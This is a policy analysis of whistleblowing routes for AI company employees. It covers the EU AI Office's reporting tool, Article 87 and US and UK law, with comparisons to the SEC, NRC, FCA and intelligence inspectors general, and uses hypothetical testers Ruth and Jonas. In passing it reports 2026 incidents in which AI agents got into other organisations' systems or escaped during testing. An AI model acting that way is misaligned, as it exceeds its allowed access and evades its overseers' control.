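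Ireland matters because several American AI companies have their European base there. In a guide to the directive that predates the tool, Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Koch of AIWI found that Ireland had not designated anyone to receive disclosures about AI. People could still go to the country's Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

Employees of frontier developers face much less confusion than the recruiter. The whistleblower tool accepts reports about their companies' models and most of the products those companies build on them, and the AI Office forwards reports that belong elsewhere. National authorities can also pass on suspicions about a system that the AI Office supervises. The office then has four months to say whether it will act, according to the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. An employee's worst mistake would be to use one of the complaint forms,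 because an office can forward a misdirected report but cannot make it anonymous afterwards.

### Protection from retaliation since August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but little legal protection. The Commission warned users that the law did not protect them from employer retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. It said the Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026.

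The protection comes from a single sentence in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, which applies the directive to reports of infringements and to the people who make them. It began on 2 August as planned. The amendments of July 2026 delayed several of the Act's most important parts, including the duties for high-risk systems, but they did not change the Act's general starting date, which governs Article 87.

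AIWI had argued that the directive already protected whistleblowers, because it covered product safety and the AI Act is a product-safety law. The Commission accepted that some reports would qualify because they also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, but said that the directive would not automatically cover breaches of the AI Act before August.

AIWI's argument is plausible for a defective product sold to the public. It is harder to make for a company's duty to assess whether its model could help with cyberattacks, because that duty looks less like an ordinary product rule. The argument would also make Article 87 largely redundant, though legislators sometimes repeat a rule to remove doubt. The dispute could still matter to someone who reported in spring 2026 and has since lost their job.

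Jonas now has fairly strong protection. He needs only a reasonable belief that there was a breach, as under many American laws, so he stays protected even if an investigation finds none. If the company dismisses him, it must prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with his report. If it can't, he can get his job back with full back pay. The directive also lets him reveal trade secrets if this is necessary to expose the breach. It protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of his report, whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

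The employee doesn't have to warn the company first. He can also go to the press and keep his protection if he has reported the breach and nobody has taken appropriate action within the three-month deadline for feedback, or if he reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

Protection against retaliation depends on the country. The AI Office can't order a company to reinstate anyone, and Jonas would have to bring his claim in France under the French law that implements the directive. In 2024 the Commission found that several member states' laws still fell short on which reports they covered and how they protected people from retaliation. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to Brussels. Their advice may be too cautious, because the directive protects people who report to EU bodies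 on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, but a French lawyer should confirm this before Jonas relies on it.

### Reporting to Brussels from California

Ruth can also use the tool, because the AI Office accepts reports from abroad and is responsible for models sold in the EU, wherever their makers are. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* warns that the office cannot protect American employees from retaliation. Legal protection does not depend on citizenship. According to Koivula and Koch, the directive covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU one. Ruth presumably does not work in the EU or have an EU contract.

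AIWI thinks confidentiality, expertise and enforcement may still be good reasons for Americans to report to the EU's AI Office. It compares them with foreigners reporting to the SEC, who received 20% of the agency's whistleblower awards in 2021. The comparison slightly overstates the case, because the AI Office, unlike the SEC, doesn't pay for useful tips.

AIWI also suggests that Americans might get protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders. A report to the EU channel would not count, so Ruth would have to report separately to the SEC, and under the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling she would have to do so before the company retaliated.

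California's laws don't fill the gap. The AI Act is not a federal, state or local law, so section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of it, and SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign authority. If the same facts also suggest a breach of American law, Ruth would have a better argument, but a court might have to decide whether a European office counts as a "government agency" under the Labor Code.

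Sending the test logs could also be a legal risk, because the federal immunity for trade secrets covers confidential reports to American officials but doesn't mention foreign governments. Ruth could reduce the risk by describing the tests and leaving out the logs, which the AI Office has the power to demand from the company. Even the description might reveal a trade secret, so she should see a lawyer before she opens the form.

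### What is known about the results

The Commission has published no figures on how many people have used the tool, what they reported or what happened next, and there is no independent assessment of it. The most detailed praise comes from AIWI, which advised the AI Office on the tool's policies and how to explain them to the public. Blueprint for Free Speech had also campaigned for a channel like this. AIWI discloses its role, which it calls limited, and says that it cannot verify the protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the Act.

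Slightly more is known about enforcement. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

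The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents had got into other organisations' systems, having found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Employees might be somewhat encouraged that the office asked again when the first answer wasn't good enough. However, the break-in at Hugging Face was public knowledge by July, and nothing suggests that a whistleblower prompted the questions, so they aren't evidence that the whistleblower tool works.

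### What the AI Office could do about Ruth's concerns

Ruth's company sells its current model in Europe, so the AI Office could investigate the false account of the cyberattack tests. The Act requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. These include cyber offence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Ruth would not have to argue about whether a human was directing the attacks, which she might have to do in California.

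A false statement on a company's website doesn't obviously break the AI Act. She would argue that the company can't have properly assessed a risk if its own logs contradict what it says about that risk. The AI Office could demand the risk assessment and test results, and fine the company for misleading answers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

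The investigation itself might expose her. If officials asked for the results of one test on a particular date, the company would check who had seen them. A broad request like those the office sent in August would make her harder to identify, and she could use the inbox to ask for one.

The Act might not cover her report about the unreleased model, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, in which agents escaped or misbehaved during testing. Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reports risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

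The AI Office's ability to act therefore depends on whether the company plans to launch the model in Europe. If it does, Ruth can argue that selling the model with safeguards that would fail within a day would breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. The office would know from her warning what to examine, and could restrict the model's sale if she was right. Jonas could give the same warning with legal protection, because the directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have. If the company launches only in the United States, the AI Office can do very little.

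The EU channel might also be too slow. A company could launch the model a month after Ruth wrote in, and the AI Office would still have two months left to give her feedback. She would do better to start with the California Attorney General, because the law protects her more clearly there. She could also ask her lawyer whether an anonymous report to Brussels is worth the extra risk. If Jonas has seen the same results, he is better placed than she is to send that report.

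## What do older reporting systems in other fields show?

The EU's AI channel is a year old and has no published results, but other fields have taken reports from insiders for much longer. The SEC pays people for tips about financial fraud, and the NRC takes safety warnings from nuclear workers. UK law lists which regulators handle which subjects. Staff at American intelligence agencies, where most of the evidence is secret, can go to an inspector general. Insiders in these four systems have clearer directions on where to report than AI employees do now, but each system has failed some of them.

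### The SEC pays for information

Someone who suspects securities fraud fills in one form and doesn't need to know which part of the SEC deals with the subject. According to the law firm DiCello Levitt, the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence reads every tip and considers how reliable and detailed it looks and whether it describes a possible violation. The office can send the tip to specialists elsewhere in the SEC, to investigators or to another agency. Enforcement staff examine the most promising tips more closely and decide whether to open a formal investigation.

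A separate Office of the Whistleblower runs the SEC's programme and handles the awards. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the terms. If original information leads to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the whistleblowers share 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. For smaller awards, the SEC normally starts from the full 30%. It pays less to people who wait too long to report, and it reduced eight awards for that reason in fiscal 2025. It reduced four more because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

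The table uses the SEC's own figures, from that report and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), except for the 2024 tip total, which comes from the law firm Phillips & Cohen.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| People who won awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awards | over $255 million | over $60 million |

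Two people sent more than half of the tips in 2024 and almost half in 2025. Excluding their tips, the total rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000. An AI office that lets anyone submit a form should expect a few such senders, and will need a quick way to set their messages aside without missing a real warning.

Payments fell partly because one award of about $98 million, which two people shared, had raised the 2024 total. Excluding that award, payments still fell by roughly 60%, although about as many people received awards as in 2024.

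An older published estimate put the Office of the Whistleblower's staff at 30 to 50, which would mean 500 to 830 tips per employee in fiscal 2024, or about 220 to 370 without the two prolific senders. These ranges don't measure actual workload, because another office reads the tips first and the whistleblower staff also handle award claims. Still, a popular programme probably needs far more readers than its own small office can supply.

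The SEC's whistleblower programme produces cases. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, credits tips with over $6 billion in sanctions. The SEC had paid $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by early 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New Report Emphasizes Importance of SEC Whistleblower Program*.

The chances of any one tip succeeding are much harder to work out. In fiscal 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, so about one claimant in seven succeeded. But people can only claim after the SEC has won a case, so that figure leaves out every tip that led nowhere. *Going Darker*, an article in the University of Illinois Law Review, criticizes the SEC for not publishing data that compares successful and unsuccessful tips, such as how many came through a lawyer. The 2025 report still doesn't give the number of tips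 that led to an investigation.

Some evidence suggests that people respond when the law points them to one recipient. Tips to the SEC rose 17% to 5,282 in fiscal 2018, the year the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank protects only people who report to the SEC. The SEC thought the ruling might be part of the reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*. Tips were already growing, but by an average of only about 8% a year since 2012.

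### Silencing agreements and the size of the fine

Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on in 2024, bars companies from using contracts to keep people from sending tips to the SEC. A company can violate the rule just by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC enforces the rule itself, so an employee who has signed such an agreement doesn't have to sue her employer to challenge it. In fiscal 2017, for example, the SEC brought several cases against companies that had retaliated against employees or hindered them from reporting. The rule's strength depends on the SEC's interest in enforcing it, which Debevoise found had weakened by 2026.

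This is one of the easiest parts of the SEC's design to copy, and AI employees have already needed it. Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so a contract that stopped Ruth from describing the unreleased model to CAISI would not clearly violate it. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to override confidentiality agreements for every protected disclosure, which would close that gap.

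Rewards would be harder to transfer. The SEC pays a reward only if sanctions exceed $1 million, which is the most California can fine a company for one violation of SB 53. A Californian programme on the same terms would pay nothing for a single violation. Without the threshold, the maximum 30% share would be $300,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. That reward would replace about six months' income for someone who might lose both the job and the shares.

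A share of a fine is also the wrong payment for a warning that prevents harm. If Ruth's report persuaded her company to fix the unreleased model's safeguards before launch, there might be no fine to share. Even at the SEC, one whistleblower in fiscal 2025 helped staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a good deal of time, but got no payment because the SEC had not collected any money when it issued its final order.

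### Nuclear workers and the NRC

A nuclear worker with a concern can speak to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector based at the plant, or call or write to the agency. Allegation coordinators at the NRC log the concern and stay in contact with the worker. Managers and technical staff then decide how to check it, which may mean an inspection or an investigation. The NRC writes to the worker to acknowledge the concern, and again at the end to explain what it found.

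The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines an allegation as an unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in something it regulates. A weak safeguard can be an inadequacy, so both of Ruth's concerns would fit this definition if she tested reactor controls instead of AI models.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) receives far fewer reports than the SEC. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, most containing one to three separate concerns. Over five years, the NRC confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material. The remaining concerns may still have been reasonable to report, since a worker who sees a worrying reading may not know that another team has already dealt with the cause. The NRC would presumably rather hear about it anyway.

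Frontier AI is probably closer to nuclear power than to the securities market in this respect, because it has only a few companies and few people see the dangerous results. Technical staff could properly read a few hundred reports a year. An AI office would lose that advantage if it used the same form for safety testers and for members of the public complaining about a chatbot.

### What the NRC learned at Saint Lucie

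The NRC also looks for patterns in its allegations. In 2024 it received 20 from people at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, up from four in 2023, when the typical operating site had three. Many were about staff feeling unable to raise safety problems. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their bosses. A separate team had interviewed 12 people from other departments and found they felt free to speak. A small general survey could have missed the problem, but inspectors knew where to look because of the cluster of allegations.

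Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025, and found no new problems on the second visit. Allegations about the plant dropped to three in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The drop could mean that the working environment had recovered or that workers had given up on the NRC. The NRC also sent no "chilling effect letters" in 2024, which is puzzling. These letters ask a company to repair its working environment, and the NRC typically sends one when it finds that staff are afraid to speak and that the company needs to act. The NRC may have thought the company was already doing enough.

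The programme has achieved less for workers who say their employers punished them. By the end of April 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had upheld no retaliation complaints from 2024. Most of the complaints that deserved investigation were still open, and an investigation can take a year. But of the credible complaints it had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew. The commission's figures don't distinguish workers who settled or found another job from those who were worn out.

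Anonymous reports can also fail for lack of detail. Someone at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois anonymously reported that staff were afraid to speak up, but the report was too vague for the NRC to assess. A two-way inbox like the one in the EU's AI tool would help with this.

Thirty-nine states have taken over part of the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so some concerns sent to the NRC belong with a state regulator. The NRC passes these on and leaves out the person's name if they want to stay anonymous. In 2024, teams from the NRC and its state partners reviewed 13 of the state programmes. They checked 85 of the 182 allegations those states had received and found that the states had responded promptly and appropriately, though the reviews were not independent. The arrangement still shows that a country can divide responsibility for a dangerous technology without making each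 worker learn which regulator handles what.

### What an AI office could copy from the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes monthly tables showing how many allegations it has received, confirmed and not yet resolved. A worker can look up her own plant and see whether anyone else has reported a problem there. The NRC withholds these figures for most smaller users of nuclear material, because a company with few employees could guess who had complained. An AI office would often have the same problem, since only a handful of people may work on a particular test. It could publish totals for the whole industry and break them down by company only when the numbers were large enough.

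The nuclear record is also relevant to unreleased AI models. Between 2020 and 2022, the NRC received 90 allegations from people at two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia, before either had entered commercial service. People could report concerns this early because the NRC's authority covered the reactors' construction. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts much of the work companies do before a model goes on the market, which is when a warning like Ruth's would be most useful.

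The biggest obstacle is that the SEC and the NRC enforce detailed rules, while AI regulators mostly have none. An SEC lawyer can compare a company's accounts with what it told investors, and an NRC inspector can check a valve against the plant's licence conditions. An AI office with good technical staff could confirm that Ruth's logs are genuine and that the safeguards fail within a day, but it would have no agreed standard for how well safeguards must hold before a company can release a model.

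The safety frameworks that California and New York require could partly fill the gap, because officials could check whether companies keep the promises in them. But the companies write these promises themselves, and it would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to "take appropriate measures" than a promise to use specific safeguards. An AI office could fairly quickly copy the NRC's way of receiving and checking reports, but it would not have the NRC's power over the companies until legislators wrote stricter rules.

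### The British list has no entry for AI

The United Kingdom seems to have solved the problem of knowing which agency to approach. A government order lists dozens of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, and the subjects that workers can bring to each. Workers can report concerns about railways to the Office of Rail and Road, for example, and about food to the Food Standards Agency. *Whistleblowing*, the government's guide for prescribed persons, explains that the law protects workers who reasonably believe that the subject is within the prescribed person's remit and that the information they report is substantially true.

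AI has no entry in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014) or in the public version of the list, *Whistleblowing*, which the government updated in November 2025. Neither includes the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, or the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose department runs the institute. *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) reports that the government added the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, to the list in June 2026. This gave workers such as nightclub bouncers a designated recipient for safety concerns, which AI safety testers still lack.

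If Ruth worked in London, she would have to fit her concerns into entries written for other kinds of concern. She could report the false account to the Competition and Markets Authority, which takes reports about sales practices that harm consumers, or to the business secretary, who takes reports of company fraud. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers online services under the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner covers personal data, but neither is an obvious choice for test results about cyberattacks.

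The unreleased model is harder to match to an agency. The Health and Safety Executive is listed for dangers to the public that arise from people's work, but only in industries where it enforces safety law. Local councils enforce that law in most offices and are also listed for dangers to the public, so the closest match for Ruth's warning about attacks on hospitals could be her borough council. She could tell her Member of Parliament instead, but MPs are prescribed only for subjects that appear elsewhere on the list, so she would still have to describe the danger as one of those.

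The AI Security Institute would be a better judge of her logs, but it isn't on the list, so she would have to meet the stricter conditions for disclosures to outsiders such as newspapers. It would have to be reasonable for her to go to the Institute, she could not do it for personal gain, and at least one further condition would have to apply, such as having already told her employer much the same thing. Many whistleblowers could meet these conditions, but it makes little sense for the law to treat a disclosure to the government's own experts like a disclosure to a newspaper.

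The government could correct this without an Act of Parliament, by adding the AI Security Institute through an order like the one behind June's changes. According to the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) page, a minister signed that order on 28 April and it took effect five weeks later. Preparing it no doubt took longer.

### How well the British list works

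The National Audit Office's *The role of prescribed persons* (2015) found that the law didn't require prescribed persons, such as regulators, to investigate every concern or to tell whistleblowers what happened. The regulators it examined had sensible procedures and confident staff. Even so, 10 of the 17 whistleblowers who discussed their expectations said the regulator fell short, usually because they believed nobody had investigated. The sample is too small to generalize from, and some of them may have been wrong, since whistleblowers who aren't told about an investigation have no reason to think there was one.

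The most recent large review is Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), which the government commissioned. The researchers interviewed 14 whistleblowers, and most of those who had gone to a prescribed person had known which one to choose, through their careers, their own research or a whistleblowing charity. Other participants, including lawyers and regulators, said that finding the right one could be difficult. One regulator said that up to 90% of the reports it received were outside its remit. Regulators sometimes forward such reports, but more often they tell the whistleblower to try somewhere else.

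That 90% comes from a single interview and should not be applied to the whole system. It suggests, though, that publishing a list is not enough when the divisions between regulators make sense mainly to officials. The National Audit Office warned that people who choose the wrong recipient are less likely to be protected, so a mistake can do more than delay a report. Under the current guidance, workers who make a reasonable mistake about a regulator's remit should still be protected, but few would want to test that before a tribunal.

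Grant Thornton also heard that the technology, retail, construction and manufacturing sectors have no prescribed person of their own. The missing AI entry is therefore partly due to a general weakness in the British system. The list is based on existing regulators, so it tends to leave out industries that don't have one.

Since 2017 most prescribed persons have had to publish how many disclosures they receive and how many they act on. These reports add up to 193,260 disclosures in the five years to March 2022, but the total is close to meaningless because regulators counted different things. The Pensions Regulator later changed what it counted, and its figure fell by 99.9% in a year. If several offices publish figures on AI disclosures, they will need to agree beforehand on what counts as a disclosure.

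### Secrets and inspectors general

Evidence of wrongdoing in American intelligence agencies is often classified, so staff who report it to the wrong recipient may commit a crime. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *How Do I Report?* tells them that a disclosure is protected if it goes to an "authorized recipient" and they keep sensitive information safe. They can report lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The guide advises them to write down the facts, note how secret the information is and leave the investigation to others.

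The guidance offers two main routes. A government manager can receive the disclosure but can't promise confidentiality. An inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency who doesn't answer to the employee's own managers, must keep the person's name secret unless revealing it is unavoidable in the investigation or in a referral to the Justice Department. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What Are My IC Protections?* lists 12 inspector general hotlines, and employees call the one for their own agency. This may be the clearest answer to "whom do I tell?" in any of these systems, because it depends on where people work and they don't have to classify the problem first.

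Neither guide gives figures on how many disclosures the inspectors general receive or confirm, so outsiders can't judge how well the system usually works. Protection against retaliation is also uncertain. Someone who suffers it complains to the inspector general of the same agency and, if that fails, can ask for a panel of three inspectors general from elsewhere. The intelligence community's inspector general can refuse to convene the panel, which otherwise has 270 days to decide.

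Even when an employee chooses an authorised recipient and follows the procedure, a disclosure can stall if someone else has to forward it. This happened in 2019, after an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, and the law gave the acting Director of National Intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. He held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised him that the law didn't cover it. The intelligence committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general, and Congress received it more than two weeks later. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

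Famous whistleblowing cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones, and a disproportionate share of them come from intelligence. It was the most common industry in the sample of well-known whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026).

AI companies have similar secrets, and LawAI's proposal to protect some disclosures only when they go to a secure government office follows the same logic. A short list of authorised recipients would also reassure employees who are afraid of breaking a confidentiality agreement. But this restriction is justified only if the recipients can understand the evidence and act on it, because otherwise it mainly protects the company.

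Inspectors general can help with only a small part of the AI problem, because they oversee government agencies. An NSA analyst who thought her superiors were ignoring a dangerous result from the classified model tests could go to the NSA's inspector general. An engineer at an AI company who works on an NSA contract and sees wrongdoing in that work could do the same. Ruth does not work on such a contract, and her complaint is about her employer.

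## What does an employee need in order to trust that a disclosure will be acted on?

A list of hotline numbers, like the one American intelligence agencies give their staff, only tells people where to report. An employee who knows the right number may still not call it if she expects whoever answers to misunderstand her, ignore her or accidentally reveal her name. The best evidence on these doubts among actual whistleblowers is Beri and Baker's March 2026 study of 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries.

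### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. They took only the names from these lists. For each case they read interviews, news reports and academic work, usually for 90 to 180 minutes, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and the motives. If the sources didn't settle a question, they coded the answer as unclear.

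The table gives their results for what might have held the whistleblowers back.

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear | Possible share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% |
| Worry about harming the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7–17% |

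The ranges are wide because many answers are unclear. At least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers (40%) doubted that anyone would act. If all 13 unclear cases also involved this doubt, the share would be 83%. Among the 17 clear cases it is 71%, but that may be too high, since a journalist is more likely to report that someone had doubts than that they had none. The ranges for the top three deterrents overlap too much for the study to show which is most common.

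Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases, most often through harassment, and four of the whistleblowers received death threats. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to somebody outside it. By comparison, three-quarters of the SEC's award winners tried their own organisation first, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

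Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous people whose reports had some effect. The people in it who doubted that anyone would act all made a report anyway, so the study can't show how many people kept quiet because of the same doubt. It also doesn't compare offices that set deadlines or employ experts with offices that don't.

### What might stop people from reporting at all

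In 2010 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, ran a much larger survey that included people who had never reported anything. More than 40,000 federal employees answered. The board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) lists what they said would affect their decision whether to report, to some or a great extent, if they saw wrongdoing the next day. The most common factor was whether they had enough proof (74%), followed by concern that the problem might not be serious enough (58%), the belief that nothing would be done (54%), fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal (37%) and not knowing whom to tell (33%).

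A third of these federal employees thought that not knowing where to report might affect their decision, even though federal agencies have inspectors general and must by law train staff about their rights. The share is probably higher in AI companies, whose employees have much less guidance. But if AI employees resemble federal staff, an AI office that only made clear where to report would leave the more common doubts in place.

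The survey is old, and people may not behave as they predict, but it helps correct for Beri and Baker's focus on famous cases. About a third of the federal employees whose employers had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats, roughly half the rate in the famous cases. Retaliation may have helped make those cases famous. Of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing, a third told their immediate supervisor, but only about 5% told an inspector general and 0.6% told the news media.

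### Staff who understand the report

Ganz and Koch recommend most of the conditions below in their July 2026 guide to AI whistleblowing law. The guide consists almost entirely of recommendations. Its few statistics cover how fraud comes to light, what engineers earn and how much revenue AI companies have, so they don't show whether an office that meets the conditions receives more or better reports.

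The most common worry among federal employees was about proof, and the technical expertise that the guide requires of agencies should help with it. An official who understands safety tests could read Ruth's description and ask for the one log that would settle the matter. Without that help, Ruth would have to prove everything herself, and she might give up first.

Some evidence suggests that employing experts is not enough. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has a whistleblowing team that passes reports to specialists elsewhere in the organisation. The FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023) gives the views of 21 people who had reported to it. Dissatisfied respondents felt there had been too little dialogue for the FCA to understand their concerns. The FCA has since promised that its specialists will send follow-up questions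 as early as possible. An AI office could avoid the problem by letting the person who reads Ruth's logs ask her questions directly.

Beri and Baker add that if an office often punished companies because of false reports, companies would come to expect a fine whether or not they obeyed the law, and so would have less reason to obey it. This argument comes from economic theory, not from the 30 cases, but it fits AI well because a layperson could easily mistake an ordinary test failure for a dangerous one.

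### Power to investigate

Even an expert can't act on a report if the office has no way of checking it or changing what the company does. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's survey, 90% of federal employees said it would be important to them that someone corrected the problem. The board also distinguished the belief that nothing *would* be done from the belief that nothing *could* be done, which 41% said might affect their decision about whether to report. Better management might overcome the first belief, but the second would be correct if an AI office had no legal powers.

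The FCA's range of powers lets it act on disclosures in different ways. About a third of the cases it reviewed and closed between January 2022 and the publication of its survey led to action. Sometimes the FCA restricted what a firm could do, and sometimes it only wrote a letter. In one case, a whistleblower reported that a foreign exchange firm was taking on British customers while its application for authorisation was pending. The FCA raised the matter with the firm, which withdrew the application.

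Ruth would want something close to this for the unreleased model. The FCA could act on an early warning because the firm needed its permission to operate. Officials who hear about Ruth's model before its release have no such permission to withhold. They would need some other power, such as the right to demand the test results, to make an early report worth the risk of sending it.

### Keeping names and documents secret

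Four-fifths of the federal employees said it would be important to be able to report without disclosing their identity. But leaving an employee's name out of a file often doesn't keep them anonymous. One inspector general's office told the Merit Systems Protection Board that wrongdoers can frequently use circumstantial evidence to work out who reported them.

Two of these offices gave the board nearly opposite advice. One suggested that an anonymous whistleblower stick to details that several people know and attach a list of colleagues worth interviewing, including herself. If anyone later traced information to her, she would seem to have spoken only because investigators asked. The other office advised people to let investigators reveal their names if they had already complained to management or if only a handful of colleagues knew the facts, because retaliation is easier to prove when managers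 definitely knew who had reported them. Ruth may well be in one of those situations, so she has good reason to ask a lawyer before choosing an anonymous form.

Another risk is that a court case will reveal who the whistleblower is. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes practice at four federal agencies. The FTC warns people who report in confidence that their names and complaints may come out during enforcement proceedings. It usually asks courts to let only a company's outside lawyers see the names and other confidential material. If the Internal Revenue Service wants a whistleblower to testify, it tries to consult them before deciding whether to go ahead.

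Secrecy can also hurt the whistleblower it is meant to protect. The law forbids the IRS from confirming to OSHA that someone gave it information, even when that person has lost their job and needs to show OSHA that they made a report. An AI office could avoid this problem by giving each whistleblower a dated receipt, which they could choose to show to a court.

Ruth's documents need as much care as her name, since they probably contain trade secrets. Ganz and Koch recommend systems that keep the information confidential, and Beri and Baker recommend cybersecurity measures to protect whistleblowers' identities, but neither pair has evidence about which measures reassure employees. It may be safest for an office to take a written description first and ask for documents only when it knows which ones it needs. The office would then hold fewer secrets, and Ruth would have handed over less if it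 decided not to act.

### An answer by a set date

Ganz and Koch want every office to acknowledge reports and give substantive feedback within fixed periods, and they offer the EU's deadlines of seven days for acknowledgment and three months for feedback as a model. They say that without such deadlines, potential whistleblowers tend to believe that nobody will act, and that this belief is the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. They cite no evidence for this, and Beri and Baker's ranges are too wide to confirm it. Federal employees were more likely to worry about proof than about inaction, but they worried more about inaction than about dismissal. Ganz and Koch are therefore at least right that inaction deserves as much attention as retaliation usually gets.

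The FCA survey is the best evidence on what people want to hear. Of the 21 respondents, 17 had asked for updates, but most of them did not find the updates reassuring. One complained that the FCA "didn't say if the FCA was investigating or not". Eight of the nine people who had received a final answer were dissatisfied with it. Nearly all respondents thought the FCA had explained at least moderately well how it would keep their names confidential, but they still believed that it had done nothing.

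Some whistleblowers who believed the FCA had not acted were probably wrong, since about a third of closed cases led to action. British law makes the FCA keep what it learns from firms confidential, so it had been telling whistleblowers very little. The FCA directly links this limited feedback to the belief that it had not acted. An AI office could easily repeat the mistake by sending Ruth monthly updates that told her nothing.

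Fifteen of the 21 respondents were dissatisfied with how the FCA had handled their report, and eight said they were unlikely to report to it again or definitely wouldn't, according to *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump. The FCA had invited 68 people to take part, and those who were unhappy may have been more likely to reply. Many respondents would report to the FCA again despite their complaints, perhaps because 13 of them had already tried their employer and felt ignored.

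A deadline for feedback is easier to keep than a deadline for finishing the case. Akin Gump reports that in May 2022 the FCA was still assessing 149 of the 1,179 reports it had received in 2019, and 304 of the 1,075 from 2020. Some of the delay came from protecting whistleblowers, because the FCA tries to get information from a firm without revealing that anyone has reported it, and this can mean asking indirectly. The FCA also keeps a case open until the firm has made the required changes, which can take a long time if they involve new computer systems. Unless someone explains the delay, the whistleblower can't tell whether the firm is still making changes or the report has been forgotten.

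The FCA promised to tell whistleblowers more about what it had done and why. By September 2024 it had run a six-month pilot involving its supervisors but had not repeated the survey, according to its *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024). So nobody outside the FCA can tell whether fuller answers made people trust it more.

### Published figures

An office can't tell Ruth about other people's cases, but it can publish how many reports it received, what happened to them and how long they took. Ganz and Koch recommend publishing all three. These figures should help employees who have never dealt with the office and so have no feedback of their own to judge it by. None of the studies here measured whether publishing them leads more people to report, so the case for doing so is based on common sense.

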